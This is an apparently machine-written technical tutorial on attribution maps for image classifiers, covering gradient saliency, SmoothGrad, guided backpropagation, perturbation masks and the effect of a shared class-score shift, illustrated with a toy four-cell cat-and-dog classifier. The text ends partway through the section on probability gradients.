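# Input attribution maps for image classifiers: gradient saliency and perturbation masks

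## What an attribution map is and what must be fixed first

An input attribution map is an array of numbers, one for each pixel or region of an image, that represent how much each contributed to a chosen output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". Software usually shows the array as a heatmap over the picture. People make these maps to find out which parts of the picture a neural network depended on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a model could label a set of test photographs well, but a map that marked the snow would reveal the shortcut.

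Researchers published most of the methods between 2013 and 2019 and still use them, including on newer image networks such as vision transformers, as Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. The survey shows the maps that nine popular methods produce for one photograph of a bird. The maps differ a great deal, partly because the methods measure different things, so anyone who makes or judges a map needs to know which quantity it shows.

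### Scores, probabilities and the Jacobian

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x, and returns one number for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) is an early and much-used source for gradient-based maps. Its network had 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.2 million photographs.

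The raw number for class c is the class score, or logit, S_c(x). It can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into class probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The softmax denominator sums over all the classes, so a class probability can rise because that class's score rose or because the other classes' scores fell. If every score rises by the same amount, no probability changes.

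The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all class scores with respect to all input values. It has one row per class and one column per input value, and the entry in row c and column i is the rate at which S_c changes as x_i changes. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, it has about 150 million entries, but a map for one class needs only that class's row. Backpropagation, the procedure that finds derivatives during training, computes this row in a single backward pass, with the weights held fixed and the derivatives carried back to the input image. The row is the gradient map of that class when shown as a picture.

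### A tiny change and a removal

An attribution map can show how the score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, or how the score changes when a pixel or the region around it is removed. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call a map of reactions to tiny changes "local" and a map of effects relative to a baseline "global". These terms can be confusing because much of the literature uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) do in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that covers both kinds of map.

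The simplest possible classifier already separates the two. Suppose the score is linear:

S(x) = w · x + b

In a linear classifier, each pixel i has a fixed weight w_i, and the score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The derivative of the score with respect to pixel i is w_i, so the gradient map is the vector of weights w. This map is the same for every image, whether it shows a robin, a lorry or a blank wall.

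Now take pixel i away. A classifier has no input for "nothing here", so some replacement value r_i has to go in its place, and the score falls by

w_i (x_i − r_i)

This quantity does depend on the image. It is zero wherever the pixel already equals its replacement, however large the weight.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman use this same linear score to motivate the gradient. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, and since a deep network is roughly linear in a small neighbourhood of a given image, its derivatives there can serve as the weights. Four years later, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the same example to criticise the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The gradient of a linear score is identical for all images, and they write that such a map "cannot be interpreted as saliency". They instead multiply the image by a mask,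 an array of values from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep), and differentiate the score with respect to the mask. For the linear score this gives w_i times x_i, the removal formula with r_i = 0. They add that the problem is smaller in a non-linear network but does not disappear, and they suspect it is one cause of the strong responses that gradient maps show where there is nothing obvious to see.

Both positions are partly right. The weights identify the pixel where slightly changing the value would change the score most, but they don't show what this particular picture contributed to the score.

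Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Suppose someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But the first investment produced $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second produced $10,000. Ranking the investments by derivative therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, though both rankings are correct.

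A pixel can also be replaced with a value other than zero, and the choice affects the attribution. For example, two pixels might have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score by 0.3 and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so the second ranks higher. With mid-grey (0.5), replacing the second pixel lowers the score by 0.4, but replacing the first raises it by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the first pixel now counts as evidence against the class.

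In a real network, the derivative varies with the input. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting one input value to zero equals that value multiplied by the average derivative as the input goes from zero to that value. This average equals the derivative at the image in a linear model, but the two can differ greatly in a network. Sarpong and Commey give the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply near 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. Changing the input from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but the derivative at 1 is only 0.034, so a map based on tiny changes would show the input as almost irrelevant.

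Ancona and colleagues also compare five methods that either multiply some kind of gradient by the input or remove one value at a time. They test whether the numbers for any group of pixels add up to the effect of removing that group. They prove that this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five methods give identical numbers. They explain that one number per pixel cannot represent effects that pixels have only in combination.

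### The four-cell example

A toy classifier with such a combination in it is easy to build. Its image has four cells, each with a value from 0 to 1. Cells 1 and 2 are a cat's ears, cell 3 is fur and cell 4 is a dog's snout. The classifier has two classes:

cat score = 2·min(1, x1 + x2) + x3

dog score = 2·x4 + x3

The input is all ones, and absence is 0. The cat score is then 2 + 1 = 3 and the dog score is also 2 + 1 = 3, so the softmax gives each class a probability of one half. (It is an odd animal.)

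The minimum caps the contribution of the ears, so a second ear adds nothing to the first. Fur counts equally for both classes. The snout counts only for the dog, and x4 does not appear in the cat score. The Jacobian of this four-cell example has two rows and four columns, small enough to fill in by hand. We can read exactly what the classifier uses from the formulas, which we cannot do for a trained network.

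### Five choices

Making an attribution map requires choosing the class, the output, the size of the regions, what counts as absence and how to treat the sign. These choices are necessary because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an image with d input values has d unknown importances and the prediction supplies only one number to constrain them, so infinitely many maps would fit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, and its first four items cover these choices.

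The class that the map explains must also be chosen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew their maps for the highest-scoring class, while Ancona and colleagues describe the correct class as the usual target. These classes differ only when the classifier makes a mistake, which is often the reason for making a map. In that case, a map for the highest-scoring class concerns the evidence for the error, while a map for the correct class concerns the evidence that fell short. Whether the two maps differ as they should depends on the method. A method is class-discriminative if its maps mark the evidence for the chosen class and change accordingly when another class is chosen.

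The output can be the class score, the class probability or a difference between two scores. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores when they generated images that maximise a class, because an optimiser can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Fong and Vedaldi use the softmax probability. Wang and colleagues use one symbol for "probability or logits", but the two can give different maps. In the four-cell example, removing the fur lowers both scores from 3 to 2 but leaves both probabilities at one half. Subtracting the dog score from the cat score cancels the fur and leaves 2·min(1, x1 + x2) − 2·x4.

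The map depends on the size of the region removed. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of several sizes, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares. The ears show how this can happen. The cat score stays at 3 without one ear but falls to 1 without both, so removing single cells makes the ears seem irrelevant to this classifier.

The same authors found something similar in a network that reads handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels of a zero in two ways, then deleted pixels in the order of each ranking. One ranking came from removing each pixel on its own, and the other from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages derivatives between a reference image and the actual one. At first the output changed faster under the single-removal ranking. After about 20 pixels it changed more under Integrated Gradients, which had given high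 values to the empty middle of the digit. The authors interpret this to mean that single removal is better at finding the few pixels that matter by themselves, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing pixels that matter together. That seems fair, though the crossover comes from one picture.

Absence needs a specific definition, such as black, average grey, a blur or a plausible background. In Integrated Gradients, the image that represents absence is called the baseline. Perturbation methods change parts of the image and measure how the output changes, and the content that replaces a removed part is called the fill. Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions can depend on this choice, even when the function and the prediction stay the same. Their example is the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one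 half to each input, because the product is zero if either input is zero. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns zero to x1 and the full output to x2, because x1 doesn't change between the baseline and the input.

Another choice is whether to keep the sign of each derivative. Simonyan and colleagues keep only the size, and Ancona and colleagues object that this hides evidence against the class. If the output is the cat score minus the dog score, removing the snout raises it by 2 and removing both ears lowers it by 2, yet a map of absolute values would show the snout and the ears as equally strong evidence for a cat. Evidence against a class also occurs in practice, since deleting some of the lowest-ranked pixels in the digit experiment made the output rise. However, on Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods in the comparison were poor at predicting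 whether a pixel helps or hurts. Keeping the sign is the better default, but the sign of a single pixel is unreliable on a large network.

Nine methods give nine different maps of a bird, and Deng and colleagues infer that some of the methods must lack faithfulness, meaning that their maps don't show what the model uses. As they acknowledge, this assumes that there is one truly faithful attribution. Sarpong and Commey reject that premise. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share their choices, and otherwise it reflects those choices. The linear score is an example that supports their view, since w_i and w_i (x_i − r_i) are both exact but rank pixels differently. Two maps with the same output, regions and baseline can still differ, though, because one of them uses too few samples or because a method does not compute what its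 users believe it does. Sarpong and Commey suggest first matching the output and the regions, then comparing what absence means in each method, then measuring each method's approximation error against a longer run, and calling the disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

### Two families that overlap

The textbook division of attribution methods into those that use derivatives and those that remove parts of the image is a useful introduction, but several methods have features of both. Optimised masks are a perturbation method because they delete regions to test the effect on the output, but Fong and Vedaldi find their masks by gradient descent and describe the procedure as "iterated gradients". Integrated Gradients uses derivatives but also needs a reference image, and choosing one means deciding what represents absence. Grad-CAM uses derivatives with respect to a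 late layer of the network to weight that layer's activations. This produces a coarse map of regions for one class, which looks more like an occlusion map than a gradient map.

Deng and colleagues sort attribution methods into seven families, where others use two. They group Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM, as methods that multiply the gradient by the distance of the input from a baseline. They group occlusion with RISE, which combines the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the image. Optimised masks form their own family. Three practical properties are more useful than the family name for choosing a method.

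| Method | Access needed | Network passes for one map | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | derivatives down to the image | 1 forward, 1 backward | single pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives down to the image | typically 20 to 300, each forward and backward | single pixels |
| Grad-CAM | activations and derivatives at a late convolutional layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | that layer's grid, enlarged to the image |
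| Occlusion | outputs only | 1 forward per patch position, plus 1 for the intact image | depends on patch size and step |
| RISE | outputs only | 1 forward per random mask | depends on the masks |
| Optimised mask | derivatives down to the mask | 300, each forward and backward, in Fong and Vedaldi's set-up | 28 × 28 grid, enlarged 8 times |

Sarpong and Commey give the range for Integrated Gradients, but for RISE they say only that N masks require N forward passes. The computation occlusion needs varies greatly with the size of the regions it covers. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 positions for non-overlapping 16-by-16-pixel squares, but 50,176 for single pixels. Ancona and colleagues mention an elaborate method related to occlusion that can take hours for a single image.

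Fong and Vedaldi compare the 300 iterations of their method with the 5,000 samples of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for perturbed copies of the image. The comparison slightly favors their method, because each of its iterations also includes a backward pass. The term "black boxes" in their title also needs some qualification, because the method treats the network as a function from images to outputs but requires the derivative of that function. Occlusion, RISE and LIME do not need the derivative, so someone who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs can still use them.

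## Computing a gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues' procedure starts from a linear approximation of the network. Close to an image x₀, the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score is

S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x₀) + g · (x − x₀)

where g is the Jacobian row for class c at x₀. Making the map takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the class score S_c, before the softmax.
2. Run one backward pass from that score to the input. A colour image gets three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.
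3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel.

Taking the largest absolute value gives a pixel with derivatives 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 a score of 0.5, but this step is only a convention. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes summing the absolute values as the usual practice, which would give the same pixel 0.8. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, so a map from a single pass will probably look rougher than their published maps.

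A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and if they set the colour scale when the array is displayed, the map can come out almost black. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) cap the values at the 99th percentile. They also found absolute values clearer than signed ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train most of the networks discussed here. They suggest that the sign depends on the surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background gets a negative derivative and a white ball on a dark background gets a positive one, though both are evidence for a ball. On handwritten digits, where the ink is always white, a positive derivative does indicate evidence for the class.

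The idea of explaining a single decision by its derivative is older than these networks. Simonyan and colleagues cite Baehrens and colleagues, who applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, so they used the map to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program has to name the object and draw a box around it. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. A colour segmentation program used these samples to find the full object region, and they drew the box around its largest connected piece. With five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. Their network was trained only on image labels, but the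 method had a lower error than their entry from the year before, a fully supervised system of an older design with an error of 50.0%.

This was a good result for 2013, and it showed that a network trained only on labels holds usable information about an object's position. It is weaker evidence that the map itself locates objects well, because the result also depends partly on colour segmentation. The method includes that step because a map may cover only the most telling part of an object.

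### Saturation

In the four-cell example, the cat score is 2·min(1, x1 + x2) + x3 and every cell has the value 1. The ears add up to 2, well past the cap, so a small change to either ear leaves the score alone. The two rows of the Jacobian are

| | Ear | Ear | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The ears contribute 2 of the cat score's 3 points, but they are blank in the gradient map. This is called saturation, and it happens when a feature has a large effect overall but the score is flat with respect to it at this particular image. The backward pass correctly computes a derivative of zero for the ears.

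If each ear instead had the value 0.4, their sum would be 0.8, below the cap, and the gradient would be (2, 2, 1, 0). The cat score would fall from 3 to 2.6, but the map would show the ears as the strongest evidence. A dark ear in a gradient map can therefore mean either that the classifier doesn't use ears or that the ear values already exceed the cap, and the map alone can't distinguish the two. Sarpong and Commey list missing important features as the typical failure of gradient saliency. Integrated Gradients addresses this problem because its average includes derivatives from fainter images, where the ears still affect the score.

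### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. In a linear model this gives w_i x_i, the effect of replacing pixel i with zero, and the products add up to the score minus the constant b. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the derivative is the return on an extra dollar, and the product is the return on the dollars already invested.

Much of this no longer holds when the model is nonlinear. All four cells of the cat-and-dog image equal 1, so the product of gradient and input is the same as the gradient, (0, 0, 1, 0). Its entries sum to 1, but the score is 3. The other 2 comes from the ears, whose contribution is capped and so acts as a constant at this image. The products do sum to the score in a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) with no constant terms,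 but trained networks usually have constant terms.

Smilkov and colleagues raise two further objections to multiplying the gradient by the input. A pixel with the value 0 is always 0 in the product, so if 0 encodes black, the map of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball will leave the ball out. The product also often looks sharper than the gradient partly because the photograph is sharp. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

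The colour that zero represents also depends on how the images are preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, so zero represented the average colour, and a product map for that network would be zero at average-coloured pixels instead of black ones.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. Sixt and colleagues note that in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic LRP rule gives exactly gradient times input. Agreement between the two maps therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

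### Why the maps look noisy

A plain gradient map of a real photograph is usually speckled, somewhat more densely over the object. In the course chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) warns that such fine detail suggests more precision than the map has. A dark pixel between two bright ones probably belongs to the same shape as its neighbours, so it's implausible that it has no importance.

Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckles may mark scattered pixels that are central to the decision, but they think it more likely that the derivative fluctuates too fast to be useful at a single point. To show this, they moved in small steps from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

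Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a mechanism in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built toy networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

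The derivative is a sum over all the routes through the network on which every ReLU is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of active routes that the two inputs have in common. After L layers, the correlation between their derivatives is 1/2^L, which is less than one in a thousand for ten layers. In residual networks, each layer adds its output to its input. If these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

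This theory fits the speckles well, but Balduzzi and colleagues developed it to explain why deep networks are hard to train. Their theorems concern networks with random weights, before any training, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. How much shattering remains in a trained classifier is an open question. Smilkov and colleagues did use a trained network, but their experiment examined far fewer derivatives.

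### SmoothGrad

If the derivative at a single point is unreliable, an average over nearby points may be better. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M_c is the vector of signed derivatives, and the absolute value is taken after averaging. A derivative that is 5 in one noisy copy and −5 in the next therefore averages to 0. If the absolute values were averaged instead, the result would be 5 and the speckle would remain.

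SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level and the number of noisy copies, n. On Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a sharp map and a recognisable structure, though the best level varied from image to image. On a scale from 0 to 255, this is roughly 25 to 50 grey levels, which makes the picture visibly grainy. The maps barely changed beyond n = 50, so a SmoothGrad map takes about fifty times as much computation as a plain one.

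Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye on 200 randomly chosen images. They found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights lay on the object. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists to measure against. The classifier might be using the background, in which case the more coherent map would be the worse one.

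Averaging also does little to correct saturation. In the four-cell image with 15% noise on each cell, the ears sum to 2 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so their sum drops below the cap of 1 in roughly one noisy copy in a million. Averaging fifty copies will therefore give the ears a gradient of zero again.

SmoothGrad can also produce pixel values outside the valid range. In the same example, every cell is at its maximum of 1, so adding noise pushes about half of the values above 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad introduces, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to address the problem.

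Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, differentiate the score with respect to the image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients describe the image as a sum of patterns, each with a position and a scale, from coarse shapes to fine texture. Since the coefficients determine the pixels exactly, the chain rule converts the pixel gradient into the wavelet gradient, and a single backward pass is still enough.

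Suppose the derivatives of the score with respect to two neighbouring pixels are 5 and −4.8. A pixel map shows both pixels as strong. The simplest wavelet replaces the pair with a coefficient for their sum and one for their difference, both divided by √2. The derivative for the sum is 0.2/√2, about 0.14, and for the difference it is 9.8/√2, about 6.9. Brightening both pixels equally therefore hardly changes the score, but brightening one and darkening the other changes it a lot, so the two strong pixels in the map reflect sensitivity to fine contrast.

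Kasmi and colleagues tested the method on images, sound and three-dimensional volumes. They combine it with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and report that it matches or beats other gradient methods on several measures. The method makes a map easier to interpret by letting the reader view the fine scales separately from the coarse ones. Discarding the fine scales as noise would be rash, since a network may well respond to texture that a person overlooks.

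### Three rules at a ReLU

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides methods for reducing noise in gradient maps into those that add noise and those that change backpropagation. The best-known changes to backpropagation involve the ReLU and were originally developed for a different purpose.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a DeconvNet to show what pattern in an image had activated a given unit inside a network. The DeconvNet sets every other activation in that unit's layer to zero and runs the network in reverse. To reverse max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, it puts the signal back at that value's position, recorded in a "switch" during the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero, applies the layer's filters in flipped form, and repeats these steps down to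 the pixels. They set negative values to zero because the features in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that these steps are the same as in ordinary backpropagation, except for the treatment of the ReLU. The next year, in *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks without max-pooling, so they needed a version that worked without switches. Their guided backpropagation combines the two treatments of the ReLU.

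Let y be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the gradient from the layer above. Plain backpropagation passes R back if y is positive, DeconvNet does so if R is positive, and guided backpropagation does so only if both are positive. Otherwise, each method passes back zero.

| Forward input y | Gradient from above R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
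| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit is active and counts against the class. Only the plain gradient keeps this negative influence, and Wang and colleagues consider its loss a clear drawback of the other two rules. In the third row, the unit is inactive, so a small change in its input has no effect, but DeconvNet still sends a signal through it.

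In the four-cell example, two networks that give every image the same score can have different guided maps, because guided backpropagation depends on how a network computes the score. Write s for x1 + x2. One network computes min(1, s) as s − max(0, s − 1). With all cells at 1, its ReLU has an input of 1 and receives a gradient of −2. The plain rule passes on the −2, which cancels the +2 that reaches each ear directly, so the ears get 0 as before. Guided backpropagation blocks the −2, so each ear gets 2 despite the saturation, and the map is (2, 2, 1, 0). Another network computes the same minimum as 1 − max(0, 1 − s). Its ReLU has an input of −1 and passes nothing back, so the guided map is (0, 0, 1, 0).

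The same method can be implemented in different ways. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests two versions of each modified rule, one that changes every ReLU and one that changes only those in convolutional layers. RectGrad, a later rule from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), passes the gradient on only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and is identical to guided backpropagation when that threshold is zero.

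### Why the clean maps resemble the photograph

Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines where the plain gradient produces speckles. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method mostly reconstructs the input. For some years, people had taken the crisp outlines as a sign of a better explanation.

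Their proof concerns a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. Each filter is applied to one image patch at a time and is active if it points more towards the patch than away from it. The average of all active filters therefore points in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each with a positive weight, so with enough filters the sum reproduces the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. The plain gradient adds up the same filters, but the weights from the layer above are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise.

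DeconvNet keeps the positive weights but includes filters that were never active. These filters point in all directions, so its map is also noise in a network without max-pooling. If the network has max-pooling, the pooling switches select mostly active filters, and DeconvNet also recovers the picture, with a texture-like pattern over it.

Small filters are essential to this. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random network in which each of 4,096 hidden units took the whole image as input. Even with 70,000 such units and a reduced image, the result was worse than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

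The map from a trained network reproduces less of the image. In VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, the learned filters respond to edges and other specific patterns, so plain patches drop out and an outline of the object remains. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering hardly depends on the class, because the units in the first fully connected layer all have similar gradients with respect to the image. Their direct evidence for this similarity is weak, because they compare the weights of only two randomly chosen units, but their comparisons of maps for different classes also support the argument.

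Later theory has mostly extended this account. Sixt and colleagues say their results agree with it for guided backpropagation, and they find a related failure in several other methods that modify the backward pass, including a version of LRP that follows only positive contributions. In that version, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns every starting signal towards the same direction, so the last layers, which determine the class, can hardly change the map. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it keeps its negative entries.

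Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) cover both cases with one theory in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They measure the resemblance between map and image as the cosine of the angle between them, and show that removing negative terms during backpropagation increases it. Nie and colleagues had assumed Gaussian weights, but Zheng and colleagues require only that the weights favour no direction. Their tests on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs support this wider theory. Random weights drawn from a ring, which is not Gaussian but favours no direction, gave about the same resemblance as Gaussian weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which do favour some directions, gave much less.

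Zheng and colleagues disagree with Nie and colleagues about what the resemblance means. Nie and colleagues say the maps are, in principle, unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues think the maps show the information that the network used. On a trained VGG-16, the map of a bird keeps the bird's edges but loses the leaves and branches, which don't activate the higher layers.

To test this reading, they fed guided maps back into a ResNet18, a small residual network with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and compared its responses to the maps with its responses to the original images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one group of images, the map alone produced much the same response as the original, and the network usually classified the original correctly. For the other group, the response changed a great deal, and the network misclassified the original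 more often.

The maps do contain some information related to performance. But the experiment tests whether the network can recognise an object from its outline alone. It does not establish that a bright edge in the map contributed to the classification, and an untrained network, which has no decision to explain, produces an even more complete picture.

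## Whether a gradient map separates one class from another

A plain gradient map can change with the chosen class. In the four-cell example, both rows of the Jacobian mark the fur, but only the dog's row marks the snout. Concluding that this difference explains why the classifier favors one animal assumes that the classifier's predictions determine its gradients, and that large derivatives fall on the evidence in the image. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

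### Adding the same function to every score

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities alone, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can differ from image to image. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to the score of every class:

S̃_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)

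Adding the same function g(x) to every class score S_k puts a factor exp(g(x)) in the numerator of the softmax and in each term of the denominator, and these factors cancel. The old and new classifiers therefore give the same probabilities for every image and have the same training loss. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇S_k to ∇S_k + ∇g. If g(x) = v · x, the added gradient is v, which can be any image.

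In the four-cell example, adding g(x) = 10·x2 to both scores raises each from 3 to 13 and leaves each probability at one half. The cat gradient changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 10, 1, 0), so the second ear, which was blank, is now the strongest cell in the map. The dog gradient becomes (0, 10, 1, 2), so the same cat's ear also appears as the strongest evidence for a dog.

Perturbation methods have the same problem if they record the score. Removing cell 2 leaves the cat score at 3 in the original classifier but lowers it from 13 to 3 in the altered one, so the removal effect also changes from 0 to 10. The cat probability stays at one half in both classifiers when cell 2 is removed. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which delete pixels record probabilities or accuracy instead of scores.

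The argument shows that training does not rule out a term like 10·x2, but not how large such a term is in practice. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *How to Probe*. They froze a pre-trained network and trained only a new last layer. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class in that layer is a shift of the kind described above. They built two such layers that give identical predictions, then applied LRP to both. To score the maps, they arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own photograph. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

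They constructed that pair deliberately, so it shows that such a gap is possible, not that it is typical. Their comparison of training losses is more relevant to ordinary practice. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every class score. Binary cross-entropy does change, because it uses a sigmoid to turn each class's score into a separate yes-or-no probability. For a four-cell image with a cat and no snout, (1, 1, 1, 0), the dog score is 1 and its sigmoid is 0.73. Adding 10·x2 raises the score to 11 and the sigmoid to 0.99998, which the loss would penalize heavily because the image doesn't show a dog.

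On the same frozen features, last layers trained with binary cross-entropy gave consistently better localised maps than those trained with softmax cross-entropy, across several kinds of pre-training and many attribution methods. Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that the shift is the cause, but the two losses also differ in other ways. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) and *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) make similar arguments about maps built from a late layer of the network. The second paper proposes mapping the difference between two classes.

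### Score, difference and probability

For the four-cell image of all ones, three possible outputs give three different gradients:

| Output | Gradient | Gradient after adding 10·x2 to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 10, 1, 0) |
| Cat score minus dog score | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| Cat probability | (0, 0, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0, −0.5) |

The fur drops out of both the difference and the probability. For the probability, the chain rule gives

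∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The sum is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting it from (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0, −1), and half of that is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same rule for proportional changes in a feature. A feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's score more than it raises the weighted average score of all the classes.

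The ears are still missing from every original gradient, because removing the shift does not fix saturation. The sign also matters more than before, because the gradient of the dog probability is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), the exact negative of the cat's. Much of the software displays absolute values, which makes the maps for the two classes identical.

The class score is the right output for finding everything that drives one score, including evidence shared with other classes. For example, the cat score shows whether the classifier uses fur at all, which the other two outputs hide. The score also suits networks with a sigmoid for each class, since each class's probability then depends only on its own score. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores in order to concentrate on one class, but in a softmax network a score can include the unknown term g, which has nothing to do with telling that class from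 the rest.

The difference between two class scores is suited to explaining why the classifier chose one class rather than the other. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), which deals with text classifiers, calls the two classes the fact and the foil. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the same difference to rank concepts instead of pixels. The map depends on which foil the user chooses. For example, fur doesn't help distinguish a cat from a dog, but it probably helps a lot in distinguishing a cat from a lorry. For a misclassified photograph, the obvious pair is the class the network chose and the correct one.

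*DiffGradCAM* (2025) also argues for using differences between scores, because the softmax depends only on them. It also claims that the gradient of one class's score equals minus the sum of the gradients of the other scores, which is true of probabilities, because they add up to 1, but not of scores. In the example, the cat row is (0, 0, 1, 0), which does not equal minus the dog row, (0, 0, −1, −2).

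The probability is useful when there is no single rival. The formula above can also take the form

∇P_c = P_c Σ_k P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

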